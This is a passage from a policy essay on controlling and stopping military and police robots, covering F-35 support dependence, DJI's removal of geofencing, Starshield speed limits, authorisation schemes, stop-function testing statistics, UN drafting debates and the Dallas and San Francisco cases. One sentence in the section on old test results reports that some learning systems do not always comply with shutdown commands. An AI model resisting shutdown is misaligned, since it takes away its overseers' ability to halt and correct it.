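In March 2025, after the United States cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, European media asked whether the United States could also switch off its allies' F-35s. *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, from the defence website TWZ, reports the first official replies. Belgium's chief of defence said he had no indication that this was possible. The Swiss defence ministry said that nobody could block the jets by interfering with their electronics from outside. On 18 March the Pentagon's F-35 office said, "There is no kill switch." Its statement appears in *There Is No Kill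 Switch*, on the website of the jet's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

These denials are not equally informative. The Belgian general reported only that he had seen no evidence. The Pentagon office is in a position to know, but it also has jets to sell. Buyers would struggle to check for themselves, because the jet runs on millions of lines of code, as Fortune (2025) notes, and many of its electronic components are sealed. TWZ found no evidence of a switch and argued that the United States does not need one, because it can withhold the support that the jets depend on:

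- Buyers have to send many sealed components to designated facilities for maintenance and cannot repair them at home.
- An American-run computer network manages spare parts and loads mission data, including details of enemy air defences, onto the aircraft before a flight.
- Facilities in the United States process these data files under American policy, and most buyers may not test them independently elsewhere.

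If this support were lost, the fleet would shrink as parts ran out, and the remaining aircraft would be easier to shoot down as their data became outdated. The loss would not stop a jet in flight or prevent the next day's mission. It resembles an expiring authorisation, except that nobody can say in advance what the expiry date is.

The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019, mainly for buying Russian air-defence missiles, and blocked the delivery of jets that Turkey had paid for. Israel is the only buyer to have negotiated the right to operate outside the American network, install its own software and carry out major maintenance independently, but it still needs spare parts from abroad.

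In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, a Dutch state secretary for defence, suggested another option. "You can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone," he said, according to Business Standard's *Dutch official's 'jailbreak' remark on US F-35 fighter jet sparks fears*. There is no sign that anyone has tried. Even if it worked, the operator would still need spare parts and fresh intelligence about enemy radars.

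### How DJI removed its flight restrictions

A supplier can also use remote access to loosen a limit. DJI, a Chinese maker of consumer and professional drones, introduced geofencing in 2013 to keep its drones away from places such as airports and prisons. Fortune (2015) reported that DJI would tighten the geofencing with a "mandatory" update in the United States and Europe.

Ten years later DJI (2025) reversed its policy, announcing that from 13 January its apps would show the former no-fly zones in the United States as "Enhanced Warning Zones", based on official aviation data. Pilots now receive a warning and decide for themselves whether to fly on, even near airports, power plants and the White House, as heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* explains. DJI had begun the same change in Europe a year earlier.

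DJI argues that regulators have since set up their own zones and means of identifying drones, and that the operator bears final responsibility. That is reasonable for a manufacturer, but anyone who counted on the geofence to protect an airport was relying on DJI's continued goodwill, because the company had always described it as voluntary. The change reached a drone only if its pilot connected the app to the internet and clicked "Update". Otherwise the drone kept the old restrictions, just as a disconnected drone does not receive a revocation.

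For a military or police robot, the equivalent would be an update that widens the permitted area or removes a time limit. A buyer that checks updates only for malicious code could miss such a change, because the update would be genuine and work as the supplier intended.

### The Starshield speed limit of 2026

Whoever controls a drone's satellite link can restrict the drone without altering it. Ukrainian forces fly many drones using Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and Starshield, a version for military and government customers. The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that the forces found in October 2026 that Starshield terminals on their drones no longer worked above about 160 km/h. A Ukrainian communications specialist said that the forces had received no warning and that the limit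 had disrupted several missions.

Slower drones could keep operating, but the limit affected the fast interceptors that chase Russian attack drones. The headline of Stanciuc (2026) includes the quotation "We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor."

Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for the Starshield limit, and the accounts conflict:

- Banco and Slattery (2026), two Reuters reporters, cited sources in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*.
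- President Trump denied ordering any restrictions, while Vice President Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk, according to the Associated Press in *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine* (2026).
- Musk said that the US government controls Starshield. He acknowledged slowing only the ordinary Starlink service, because Ukraine had broken its terms of use, which Ukrainian officials denied.
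- Other press reports, summarised in Kyiv Independent's *Pentagon watchdog rejects bipartisan plea to investigate Starlink disruption, AP reports*, claimed that Musk had proposed a restriction to Trump, and that Trump told him on 21 October to lift it.

Some of these accounts are compatible, since the White House could have approved Musk's idea, but Trump's denial is harder to reconcile with the others. Full speed returned on a Saturday in late October, according to a CNN report relayed by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa in *Пентагонът отказа разследване на прекъсванията на Starlink и Starshield в Украйна*. Nine senators from both parties had asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, but he referred them to the Air Force.

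In November, Ukraine reported new Starshield speed limits on military drones, according to the headline of SatNews' *Ukraine Reports Renewed Starshield Velocity Restrictions on Military Drones* (2026). Jim Himes, the congressman due to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January, then warned in a letter that his committee could not approve money for government systems that the government does not fully control. The Greek financial newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported on the letter in *ΗΠΑ* (2026) and said it was still unclear who was responsible for the limits.

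A congressional aide told the Associated Press that Starshield was created partly because of concern about Musk's control of Starlink, which he had ordered shut off in parts of Ukraine in 2022. Four years later, senators still could not find out whether a company or a government had restricted Starshield.

Restricting a satellite link is also a dangerous way to withdraw a weapon, because a strike drone with onboard guidance might continue its attack after losing the link. A supplier or government should instead prevent the weapon from taking off.

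### Operator, state or supplier

The unit that operates a robot is often the first to notice a fault, and it can stop using its own robots at once. But it sees only a few of the fleet's failures and may have strong reasons to keep its robots in service.

The state is the natural holder of the power to withdraw a fleet because it can compare reports from all its units and is responsible under international law for how its forces use the weapons. However, a ministry may act slowly or keep a faulty weapon in service to avoid embarrassment.

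The supplier usually understands the software best and may be the only one able to repair it. EU law will also oblige suppliers of some AI systems, including certain police systems, to correct, withdraw, disable or recall faulty ones. But a supplier has commercial interests and answers to its own government, which may want something from the buyer. If a foreign company can ground a state's drones during a war, that is a military risk for the state even if the company has never used that power.

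Whoever holds the power to take a fleet out of use, others may gain it by breaking into the holder's systems or recruiting someone on the staff. Borja (2020) cites a US government report that found poor password management and unencrypted communications in weapon systems.

Requiring several parties to agree makes misuse harder, but it also makes a necessary withdrawal less likely to succeed. Suppose five people share the power to order a fleet withdrawal. Each has a 90 per cent chance of being reachable in an emergency and a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt or having lost their code to an enemy. Both figures are invented, and the five are assumed to be independent.

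| Who must agree | A needed withdrawal succeeds | An enemy or insider could order one |
|---|---|---|
| One designated person | 90% | 5% |
| Any one of five | 99.999% | 23% |
| Any three of five | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| All five | 59% | Less than 0.0001% |

Frankel's split codes are attractive because requiring three of five holders is better on both counts than relying on one. But real holders are not fully independent. If all five officers use the same network, one break-in could expose all their codes, so at least some of them should belong to different organisations and use different equipment.

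The number of people who must agree should also depend on the action. One commander should be able to ground a single unit's drones, because a mistake does little harm and others can reverse it. Grounding a whole fleet in wartime could lose a battle, so it should require the agreement of several people who can respond within minutes. Returning the fleet to use, or loosening a limit as DJI did, is rarely as urgent and could require more people to agree.

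If a fleet's authorisation expires unless it is renewed, whoever can block the renewal can ground the fleet. If the army, the ministry and the supplier must all sign each renewal, any one of them can ground the drones by refusing. If any three of five holders can renew, grounding the drones takes three refusals. A buyer that fears its supplier could therefore give it only one of the five signatures, or none. The supplier could still withhold spare parts, and a satellite operator could still cut the drones' satellite link.

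## What armed forces require, and how a stop function is tested

An armed force that can order its robots to stop also needs to know how reliably they will do so. Several governments have published rules or positions on stopping robots, and most say that people should be able to switch off a deployed machine that does not behave as intended. None says how often the switch may fail, so the engineers who test it have to choose an acceptable failure rate themselves. The number of trials they need depends heavily on that rate.

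### The American rules

The US directive on autonomous weapons requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The weapon has to detect the limit itself, perhaps with a runtime monitor, because the rule applies even without a stop order. A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must likewise detect when its link is down, because it may not choose new targets during that time.

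The directive also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching the system's functions on and off. A munition with a clearly labelled switch that works only before launch would arguably comply. Only the definition of an "operator-supervised" weapon requires a way to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, and it does not specify how much damage is unacceptable.

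In February 2020, the Department of Defense adopted a broader rule as one of five ethical principles for AI. The "governable" principle requires the department to be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The Defense Innovation Board, the advisory committee that drafted the principles, had proposed "human or automated" disengagement, but the final wording does not specify who or what should disengage or deactivate a system. The principle covers all military AI, including software that does not fire weapons, but it does not cover weapons that attack autonomously without AI, such as older air-defence guns.

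### What allies, China and Russia have published

The American wording has spread. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Under the declaration, states should have safeguards against failure, such as "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems", and should check that critical safety features have not degraded in systems that keep learning in use. NATO's principle of governability, from its 2021 AI strategy, closely follows the American one, and the alliance kept it when it revised the strategy in 2024. The similarity shows that many governments accept the American formula, but not that each has worked out for itself what a stop function needs.

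The British Ministry of Defence puts more weight on testing. Its JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), applies principles the ministry adopted in 2022, which call for regular tests of reliability, particularly when a system learns or moves to a new setting. The document also makes a named senior officer in each part of the ministry responsible for AI.

China's 2022 working paper to the GGE makes stopping central to its distinction between unacceptable and acceptable autonomous weapons. It calls a weapon unacceptable if it has five characteristics, one of which is that nobody can terminate its operation once it has started, and acceptable if people can suspend it at any time. Read literally, the definition of "acceptable" excludes any munition in its final dive, because every dive reaches a point after which it can't be stopped. If a weapon must have all five characteristics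 to be unacceptable, a manufacturer could avoid that label by fitting almost any stop function, however poor.

Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it accepts human control as a principle but wants states to choose its forms and methods. It also said that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, according to an automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. On the morning of 2 September, Russia had asked the GGE to delete a reference to national "policies, doctrine, and procedures", explaining that it has somewhat different measures in other documents, according to the session transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

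These texts differ most in how binding they are. Under the US directive, for example, senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but one person can waive that requirement.

| Text | Does it bind anyone? | Who can waive or change it |
|---|---|---|
| US directive | Yes, the Department of Defense | The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review. The department can amend the text but must notify Congress. |
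| US "governable" principle | Only as department policy | The secretary of defense |
| Political Declaration | No | Each state decides how far to follow it |
| NATO principle | Only politically | Allies change the text together, and each applies it to its own forces |
| JSP 936 | Yes, the ministry, as internal policy | The ministry |
| Chinese and Russian positions | No | Each government |

Neither a foreign government nor an injured civilian could enforce any of these requirements directly. They matter mainly because they give officials inside a ministry grounds to reject a weapon, though this depends on the officials having the staff and authority to test it.

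In May 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing of American weapons to cut its staff from 94 to about 45. His AI strategy of January 2026 described slow testing and certification as barriers to fielding AI, and it set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The board might be able to waive some of the directive's testing rules, since the directive is not a statute. Neither measure repealed the directive or the 2020 principles, but both make it easier to field a weapon whose stop function has had little independent testing.

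International commitments also lost support. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration that covered human responsibility and robust testing. The United States and China did not sign.

### Deactivation in the weapon review

A state's lawyers can ask for evidence about the stop function before the weapon enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, obliges its parties to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures and some parties have none, as Ukraine told the GGE on 2 September.

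No general rule of law requires an abort function, so a reviewer cannot reject a weapon simply for lacking one. The reviewer can ask whether lawful use depends on it:

- Would the limits set before launch be enough to keep an attack lawful if nobody could intervene afterwards?
- If not, how late can an operator stop the attack, and how often does the attempt fail?
- What does the weapon do when its link fails, and where does it come down?
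- If it finds no target, how does its warhead become safe?
- Which changes to the software, the radio or the area of use would make these answers out of date?

The first answer may be yes for a ship's gun at sea, in which case the others matter less. It is probably no for a munition searching a town, so the legal conclusion depends on test results. The reviewer could approve the munition with conditions, such as a ban on using it where jamming exceeds the level at which its wave-off worked in trials.

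A legal reviewer has more influence before the contract is signed than after delivery. A note for a briefing by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), describes procurement as the phase in which states specify how people and machines will interact, conduct legal reviews and carry out assurance. A ministry that writes a maximum failure rate for the stop function into the contract can refuse a weapon that exceeds it. If its lawyers first ask for the figure after delivery, the ministry may have to choose between a weak stop function and an expensive redesign.

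States disagree about when a modified weapon needs a new review. According to the United Nations transcript of the morning session on 2 September, the GGE discussed a draft that called for one if a change had a "substantial" impact on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. The United Arab Emirates liked this threshold because it spares minor changes from automatic review. New Zealand objected that a state may need a review to find out whether the impact is substantial. Russia wanted to delete the clause as superfluous, while Switzerland and Chile insisted on keeping it. The United Kingdom suggested "material", a term weapon reviewers already use, and the chair adopted it, according to the transcript of the next day's session.

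Neither word makes clear whether a change to the stop function counts. Suppose an update adds two seconds to the time a munition takes to process an abort. The update does not alter how the munition finds or attacks targets, so it would trigger a review only if someone argued that slower aborts change the weapon's effects. Slower aborts do change them, because some attacks that an operator could have cancelled would go ahead. A clause that listed the stop function alongside the targeting functions would make clear that such an update needs a review.

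### Bench tests and deliberate faults

Testers usually begin with parts on a bench. They connect the receiver, the controller and the weapon lock, send stop orders, and measure how long each part takes to respond. They can repeat this every few seconds, day and night, while they heat, chill or shake the parts or drain the battery. A bench test can show that a relay sticks at minus 20 degrees, but not that the robot's frame blocks the antenna when the robot turns.

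*Fault injection* means causing failures on purpose to see whether the stop still works. Testers might freeze the main computer, cut a wire, load an expired key, replay an old message or let the supply voltage sag. With 20 kinds of fault and six operating modes, testing every fault in every mode takes 120 trials, and testing every pair of faults in every mode takes 1,140. Pairs are worth testing because an operator often wants to stop a robot because something has already failed. The method's weakness is that testers can inject only the faults they have thought of.

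### Simulation and trials under jamming

A computer can simulate a million dives overnight, varying when a civilian appears, how fast the operator reacts and how good the link is. No test range could cover so many cases, and nobody gets hurt in a simulation. But a simulation contains only what its builders put in. If they assumed that each radio message is lost independently of the others, it would badly underestimate how often bursts of jamming stop the vehicle in the heartbeat example. Engineers therefore have to compare the simulation with trials of the real machine, particularly in conditions where the simulation predicts that the stop will only just work.

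Trials under jamming are easy to do badly. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. Suppose an operator has a 10-watt transmitter 10 km from the robot, an enemy has a 1-watt jammer 1 km from it, and both use similar antennas:

*operator's signal / jammer's signal = (10 / 10²) / (1 / 1²) = 0.1*

At the robot, the jammer's signal is ten times as strong as the operator's. If testers stand 100 m from the robot without moving the jammer, the operator's signal becomes 1,000 times as strong as the jammer's. The stop will almost certainly work, and the testers could truthfully report that it worked under jamming. A useful report therefore gives the distances, the powers and the type of jamming. Testers can also measure the margin by raising the jammer's power until the stop fails, which is better still.

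Jamming also disrupts other people's radios and navigation, so these trials need a remote range or a shielded chamber. A chamber also keeps foreign intelligence services from listening in, but it is too small for a robot to drive or fly normally.

Field trials also have to include the crew. An operator who knows that an exercise is about aborts will watch for a reason to abort, so a fair trial would mix a few problems into many uneventful missions without telling the crew when, or whether, to expect one.

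### Proving the stop logic

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that the controller's rules always lead to a stop. They describe the controller as a set of states and the events that move it between them, then write down a property, such as "after a valid stop order, the weapon locks within half a second and stays locked until an authorised person resets it". A program called a *model checker* explores every state the controller can reach and either confirms the property or returns a sequence of events that breaks it.

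A stop controller can be simple enough for a program to check every combination of its states. One with six operating modes, a link that is up or down, a key that is valid or expired, a weapon lock that is on or off and a heartbeat count from 0 to 15 has 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 16 = 768 combinations. A program can check them all in moments, including those that testers would probably never try, such as a stop order that arrives just as the key expires. Target-recognition software is far too complex to check this way, which is another reason to keep it separate from the stop controller.

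A model checker given the Patriot batteries' settings and the property "no launch without an order to fire" would have quickly found the sequence that led to the fatal F/A-18 shootdown: with the system in automatic mode, a false missile track appeared, the launchers were brought to ready, and a missile launched. But someone would first have had to specify that property, and the system's designers considered firing in those circumstances correct.

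A proof also covers only the model, so it applies to the robot only if the order arrives, the relay opens and the robot runs the program the engineers analysed. Proofs can extend to real software, however. In a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, engineers rebuilt the software of an unmanned Boeing helicopter around seL4, an operating-system core that others had proved correct. Professional hackers given control of one non-critical part of the system could not break into the flight controls.

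### How many trials are enough

Suppose a ministry wants to show that a stop function fails less than once in 1,000 uses, the same figure that American test ranges set for flight termination. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, that chance has to be no more than 5 per cent:

*0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000*

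In other words, a stop function that only just missed the target would have at most a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. If the test plan allows one failure, the testers have to add the chance of exactly one, and the requirement rises to about 4,740 trials:

*0.999ⁿ + n × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05*

| To show that it fails less than | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure |
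|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 uses | 29 | 46 |
| Once in 100 uses | 299 | 473 |
| Once in 1,000 uses | About 3,000 | About 4,740 |
| Once in 10,000 uses | About 30,000 | About 47,400 |

A robot that stops correctly 29 times out of 29 in a demonstration could still have a failure rate of nearly one in ten.

Good systems can also fail the test. A stop function that fails once in 2,000 uses, half the rate the ministry allows, has a 78 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. Testers are therefore tempted to extend the test by 1,740 trials after one failure and claim success if there are no more. If they decide to do so only after seeing the failure, a system that should be rejected has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing, so their confidence is about 92 per cent, not 95. They should choose the rule before they start. If engineers repair the cause of a failure, they have changed the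 system, and the earlier successes may no longer count.

Running 3,000 trials is practical for a ground vehicle. At one every ten minutes, they take 500 hours, which several vehicles could share. But every complete trial of a munition that cannot land uses one up. At a hypothetical price of $50,000 each, 3,000 munitions would cost $150 million, and many armies probably don't own that many.

Testing the parts separately makes the task much easier. Suppose a stop order passes through a receiver, an authentication chip, a controller and a weapon lock, and all four must work. If each part completes 3,000 trials without failure, the statistical evidence is as strong as 3,000 trials of the whole chain, provided the parts fail independently. At ten seconds a trial, bench-testing each part takes a little over eight hours. The calculation leaves out faults in the connections between parts, interference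 that affects several parts at once, and the operator. Testing for these problems still requires trials of the complete system, but a few hundred might be enough to find the common ones.

The condition testers are most likely to break is that trials must be independent. If 30 vehicles each stop correctly 100 times, that makes 3,000 successful trials. But some faults belong to a particular vehicle, such as a badly soldered joint that fails every time. For those faults, the sample is 30 vehicles, and the test shows only that fewer than about one vehicle in ten has the fault. Testing a single vehicle 3,000 times would reveal almost nothing about the rest of the fleet.

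### Why old results stop counting

All these figures apply to the version and the conditions that the testers used. Suppose the stop fails once in 10,000 uses when reception is good and once in 20 under jamming. In 3,000 trials with good reception, it would probably pass, with a chance of about 74 per cent. If one real stop order in ten has to get through jamming, the overall failure rate is:

*0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0051*

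That is about one in 200, five times the permitted rate. Such gaps occur in practice. The M85 submunition, for example, failed far more often in Lebanon than on a Norwegian gravel range. To show that a stop meets the target in each of five environments, and not just on average, testers need 3,000 successful trials in each, or 15,000 in all.

A software update raises a similar problem, because it may introduce a new fault. If a manufacturer releases an update every two weeks and wants full evidence for each version, its testers have to complete 214 trials a day. They will probably run a shorter *regression test* instead, which repeats earlier tests to check that what used to work still does. Sixty trials have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing a fault that blocks one stop in 20, but only a 6 per cent chance of exposing one that blocks one stop in 1,000.

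The US directive requires regression tests after changes, to check that critical safety features have not degraded, and further testing of any new operating state. It leaves the amount of testing to judgement. The best way to keep earlier test results valid is to design the robot so that most updates cannot affect the stop function. If the stop function has its own receiver, processor and battery, and engineers can show that an update changed none of them, the earlier results still largely apply. A machine that learns in the field can change without any update, and researchers have found that some learning systems do not always comply with shutdown commands. Its stop function should therefore not depend on the part that learns.

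### The dispute over "realistic" simulations

States argued in September 2026 about how closely tests should resemble actual use. The GGE on LAWS had a draft from December 2025 that called for testing and evaluation, "including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later removed the word "realistic" because its meaning was unclear. He told delegates on 2 September that the drafting had aimed to limit testing to simulations, so that no battlefield would become a testing ground. The United Nations transcripts of that day contain a range of counter-proposals:

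| Proposed by | Proposal | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Ireland | Restore "realistic" | Asks for resemblance without defining it |
| ICRC | Simulations that represent the expected environment "to the extent feasible" | Defines the resemblance but leaves room for excuses |
| Russia | Simulations "in the operational environment" | Could mean imitating that environment or testing in it |
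| United Kingdom | Simulations only "when necessary" | Lets a state rely on other kinds of test |
| United States | Tests and simulations that assess reliability, tied to the rules on attack | Avoids a general duty to understand the weapon |

Ireland argued that virtual simulations alone would not give enough certainty about how a system performs in changing situations. Brazil also preferred the word "realistic", but warned against any wording that might suggest testing weapons in real operations. According to the United Nations, Mexico said later that day that tests should reflect the unpredictability of combat, and Ukraine said that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use.

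These concerns are compatible. An army can jam a robot's radio on a closed range, with inert warheads and volunteers at the controls, without experimenting on anyone in a war. Ireland is right that a purely virtual test is not enough for a stop function, because the most important faults are often in antennas, batteries and people. The British proposal is also reasonable, because field trials can sometimes make a simulation unnecessary, but a state could use it to do fewer trials and fewer simulations. The ICRC's wording seems the best of the five. It specifies what the test should resemble, and Belgium, India, Mexico and Singapore all supported it. The Russian wording carries the risk that Brazil described, although Russia may only have meant a simulation of the environment.

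States also disagreed about whether autonomous weapons must be "predictable" and "reliable". According to the United Nations transcript of the morning session, Pakistan said that a person can judge an attack beforehand only if the weapon's behaviour can be anticipated and stays consistent. Türkiye, responding to the same draft, said that nobody can guarantee absolute predictability for any complex system, and asked the chair to restore the word "adequately". France, Israel and others wanted a similar qualifier. China wanted to delete "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable".

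The statistics support Türkiye on the narrow point, since even 3,000 trials without a failure show only that failures are probably rarer than one in 1,000. But "adequately" doesn't set a target either. One state could consider a failure rate of one in 100 adequate while another insisted on one in 10,000. The CCW's landmine rules show that its members can agree on numbers, though a single figure for every autonomous weapon would make little sense. States could instead promise to set a maximum failure rate for each weapon before testing it.

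The chair's revised draft of 3 September softened the general duty. States would no longer have to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, only that these "can be understood". In the United Nations transcript, the chair explains that understanding itself is difficult to ensure. The group adopted its report by consensus the next day, after Türkiye stated for the record that the report creates no new legal obligations and that each state will review weapons under its existing ones, according to the United Nations. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (Anews, 2026) reports that in November states gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument. They can therefore return to the wording on tests. None of the proposals from September mentions the stop function or jamming. A state could satisfy any of them by simulating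 how well its weapon recognises tanks, without ever trying to call off an attack.

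## Police robots

Police have to justify force by what a person is doing at the time, whereas the law of war lets a soldier attack an enemy combatant who poses no threat at that moment, such as one asleep in a barracks. Under the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement* (1990), officers must try non-violent means first and may shoot at people only to counter grave dangers, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury. They may intentionally kill only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". The principles are not a treaty, but UN bodies use them to interpret the right to life, which is part of treaties that bind most states.

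### Stopping up to the moment of force

The justification for shooting can disappear within a second, for example if a suspect drops the gun or a hostage steps in front of him. An operator who can no longer stop the robot would then be using unnecessary force. The principles do not mention robots or stop buttons, but their test of necessity implies that a stop should remain possible until the force takes effect. Officers must also normally warn people before firing and give them time to respond, which is pointless if nobody can stop the robot from firing when the person obeys.

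A remote operator always has slightly old information, and the order to fire takes time to arrive:

*blind time = video delay + command delay*

If the video is 0.3 seconds old and the command takes 0.2 seconds to reach the robot, nothing the suspect does in the last half-second before the shot can affect it, and that is long enough to drop a weapon. This delay adds to the operator's reaction time, while an officer at the scene has only the reaction time.

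A robot also changes the justification for force. An officer facing a gunman may fire in self-defence, but a robot has no life to defend, so its operator has to point to a threat to somebody else. The operator can usually wait, because losing the robot costs only money. This is a good reason to send robots into dangerous buildings, but it also means that operators will rarely need to use them to kill.

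### The case for armed police robots and the case against

Police want robots mostly so that officers can keep their distance from danger. A robot can look into a room where someone may be waiting with a gun, or move a suspected bomb, while officers stay back and bystanders leave. Some forces have also wanted the option of using a robot to kill an attacker who is still shooting people when officers can't reach him without being shot themselves.

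Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that weapons that select and attack people by themselves could not read tone of voice or facial expression well enough to determine whether a threat is real. They also could not judge how much force a threat warrants or talk someone into surrendering. People might behave differently in front of a machine, and it could mistake their fear for aggression.

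Crowds are especially difficult because a protest can involve pushing, blocked traffic, gas masks and covered faces without being violent, and a few violent people do not make the others a threat. The UN Human Rights Committee has concluded that police must never use fully autonomous weapons against an assembly. Two UN experts, Maina Kiai and Christof Heyns, wrote in 2016 that officers must "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that covers policing as well as war and bans autonomous weapons that target people. The organization lists an operator's ability to intervene as one element of human control.

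The weakest part of this case is the prediction that software will probably never judge people as well as an officer can. Software is improving, and officers misjudge people too. The argument about talking is also weak for remotely controlled robots, since a negotiator can speak through them. But someone must be able to intervene whether or not the prediction is right, because even a very accurate machine will sometimes be wrong.

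The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that police may come to use autonomous weapons developed to attack people in war, which the ICRC considers probably incompatible with human rights law. The ICRC wants states to prohibit any autonomous weapon that a person's presence can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The Geneva draft deals with armed conflict, so a ban in it would protect people from police use of these weapons only indirectly, by making the weapons less likely to exist.

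Neither organisation's argument about autonomous weapons settles whether police may kill with a robot that an officer controls. That happened in Dallas.

### Dallas, 2016

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, an Army reservist, killed five police officers as a protest in Dallas was ending, then took shelter in a college building. After a standoff of several hours, police sent in a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives and detonated them, killing him. CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* reports that no US police force had used a robot this way before. The charge was a pound of C4, a military explosive, according to KFYO's *Grand Jury Clears Dallas Police in 2016 Sniper Shooting*.

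Officers controlled the robot throughout, so they could have called off the attack at any time before the detonation. But an officer with a rifle can fire once and see whether the threat has ended, while the robot's pound of explosive could only go off all at once.

The police chief, David Brown, said that negotiations had failed and that he wanted to end the continuing threat to his officers. Johnson had already killed five people, and investigators later found 118 shell casings in the 13-metre hallway between him and the negotiators. But he was cornered, and police might have been able to wait or to send the robot in with something less deadly. Whether the decision was justified depends on details the public does not have, such as what Johnson said during the negotiations and whether he could have reached anyone else.

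A grand jury declined to charge the officers. News organisations asked for the negotiation transcripts, surveillance video and autopsies, but the authorities refused because the investigation was still open. The UN principles call for independent review when police kill someone. A grand jury provides some of that, but outsiders cannot tell from its decision whether it thought the killing was unavoidable or simply not a crime.

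Brown told CNN that his officers had improvised the plan in 15 to 20 minutes. MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* found nothing in the 12 pages of training papers suggesting the department had previously considered arming the robot. An inspector who examined the robot the day before would have seen an ordinary bomb-disposal robot. Police may be able to turn any robot that can carry a few kilograms into a weapon within minutes, so a ban on buying armed robots does little without a rule on how police may use unarmed ones.

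### San Francisco's vote and its reversal

San Francisco briefly adopted a rule that would have allowed something similar. On 29 November 2022 its Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, approved a police equipment policy by 8 votes to 3. According to the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), police could have used a robot in extreme circumstances to deliver an explosive charge against a violent or armed person. Only three senior officers could have authorised this. The department had no armed robots and said it did not plan to fit any with guns. Its chief, William Scott, called the option a last resort at a time when mass violence was becoming more common.

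The statement classed such a charge as an "intermediate" use of force, or in a higher category if it caused serious injury or death. A classification that depends on the outcome is a poor basis for authorising a charge, because the officer has to decide before anyone knows what the outcome will be.

A week later, after protests, the board voted unanimously to ban the lethal use of robots for the time being and sent the question back to a committee. Supervisor Dean Preston said the public had not had enough time to comment. Associated Press' *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots patrol* (2022) adds that police in nearby Oakland had wanted to arm robots with shotguns but settled for pepper spray after public opposition.

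The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy*, as now posted, prohibits using robots "as a deadly force option". Police may use them to assess suspicious devices, serve warrants, arrest suspects and deal with emergencies. The department's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operations* (2026) prohibits using drones as a force option, lethal or not.

The ban on deadly force limits what officers may do with the robots but does not change the machines themselves. The city's bomb squad owns two attachments that use a shotgun shell to fire water from a steel tube and break open suspicious packages. An officer triggers them from a safe distance. They are sensible tools for bomb disposal, but an officer who fired one at a person could injure them badly. Only the ban, the officers' training and the prospect of punishment prevent that.

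### What California's AB 481 reveals

San Francisco held its debate in public because of Assembly Bill 481 (AB 481), a California law that took effect in 2022. The police department had owned robots since at least 2010, but it acknowledged that the policy the law required was its first on using force through robots.

The law, set out in the State of California's *Government Code Section 7070* and the sections that follow it, applies to a list of equipment that it calls "military", wherever the police obtained it. The list includes unmanned, remotely piloted ground vehicles and aircraft, as well as weaponised vehicles of any kind. Before buying such equipment or using it for a new purpose, a local force needs its council's approval of a written policy that states:

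- what each type of equipment can do, how many the force wants, what they cost and how long they should last
- what officers may use it for, and under which rules
- what training officers need
- who oversees compliance, and what penalties apply
- how the public can complain

The force must publish the draft at least 30 days before a public hearing. The council may approve it only if no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe, and if the policy protects the public's welfare, safety and civil rights. The force then reports every year on its use of each type of equipment, complaints, breaches of the policy and costs. The California Department of Justice's *Guidance for Preparing Assembly Bill 481 "Military Equipment" Use Policies* (2024) adds no requirement to explain how an operator stops a robot. San Francisco's entry on its robots gives prices and training requirements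 but does not describe the robots' stop controls or what the robots do when their link fails.

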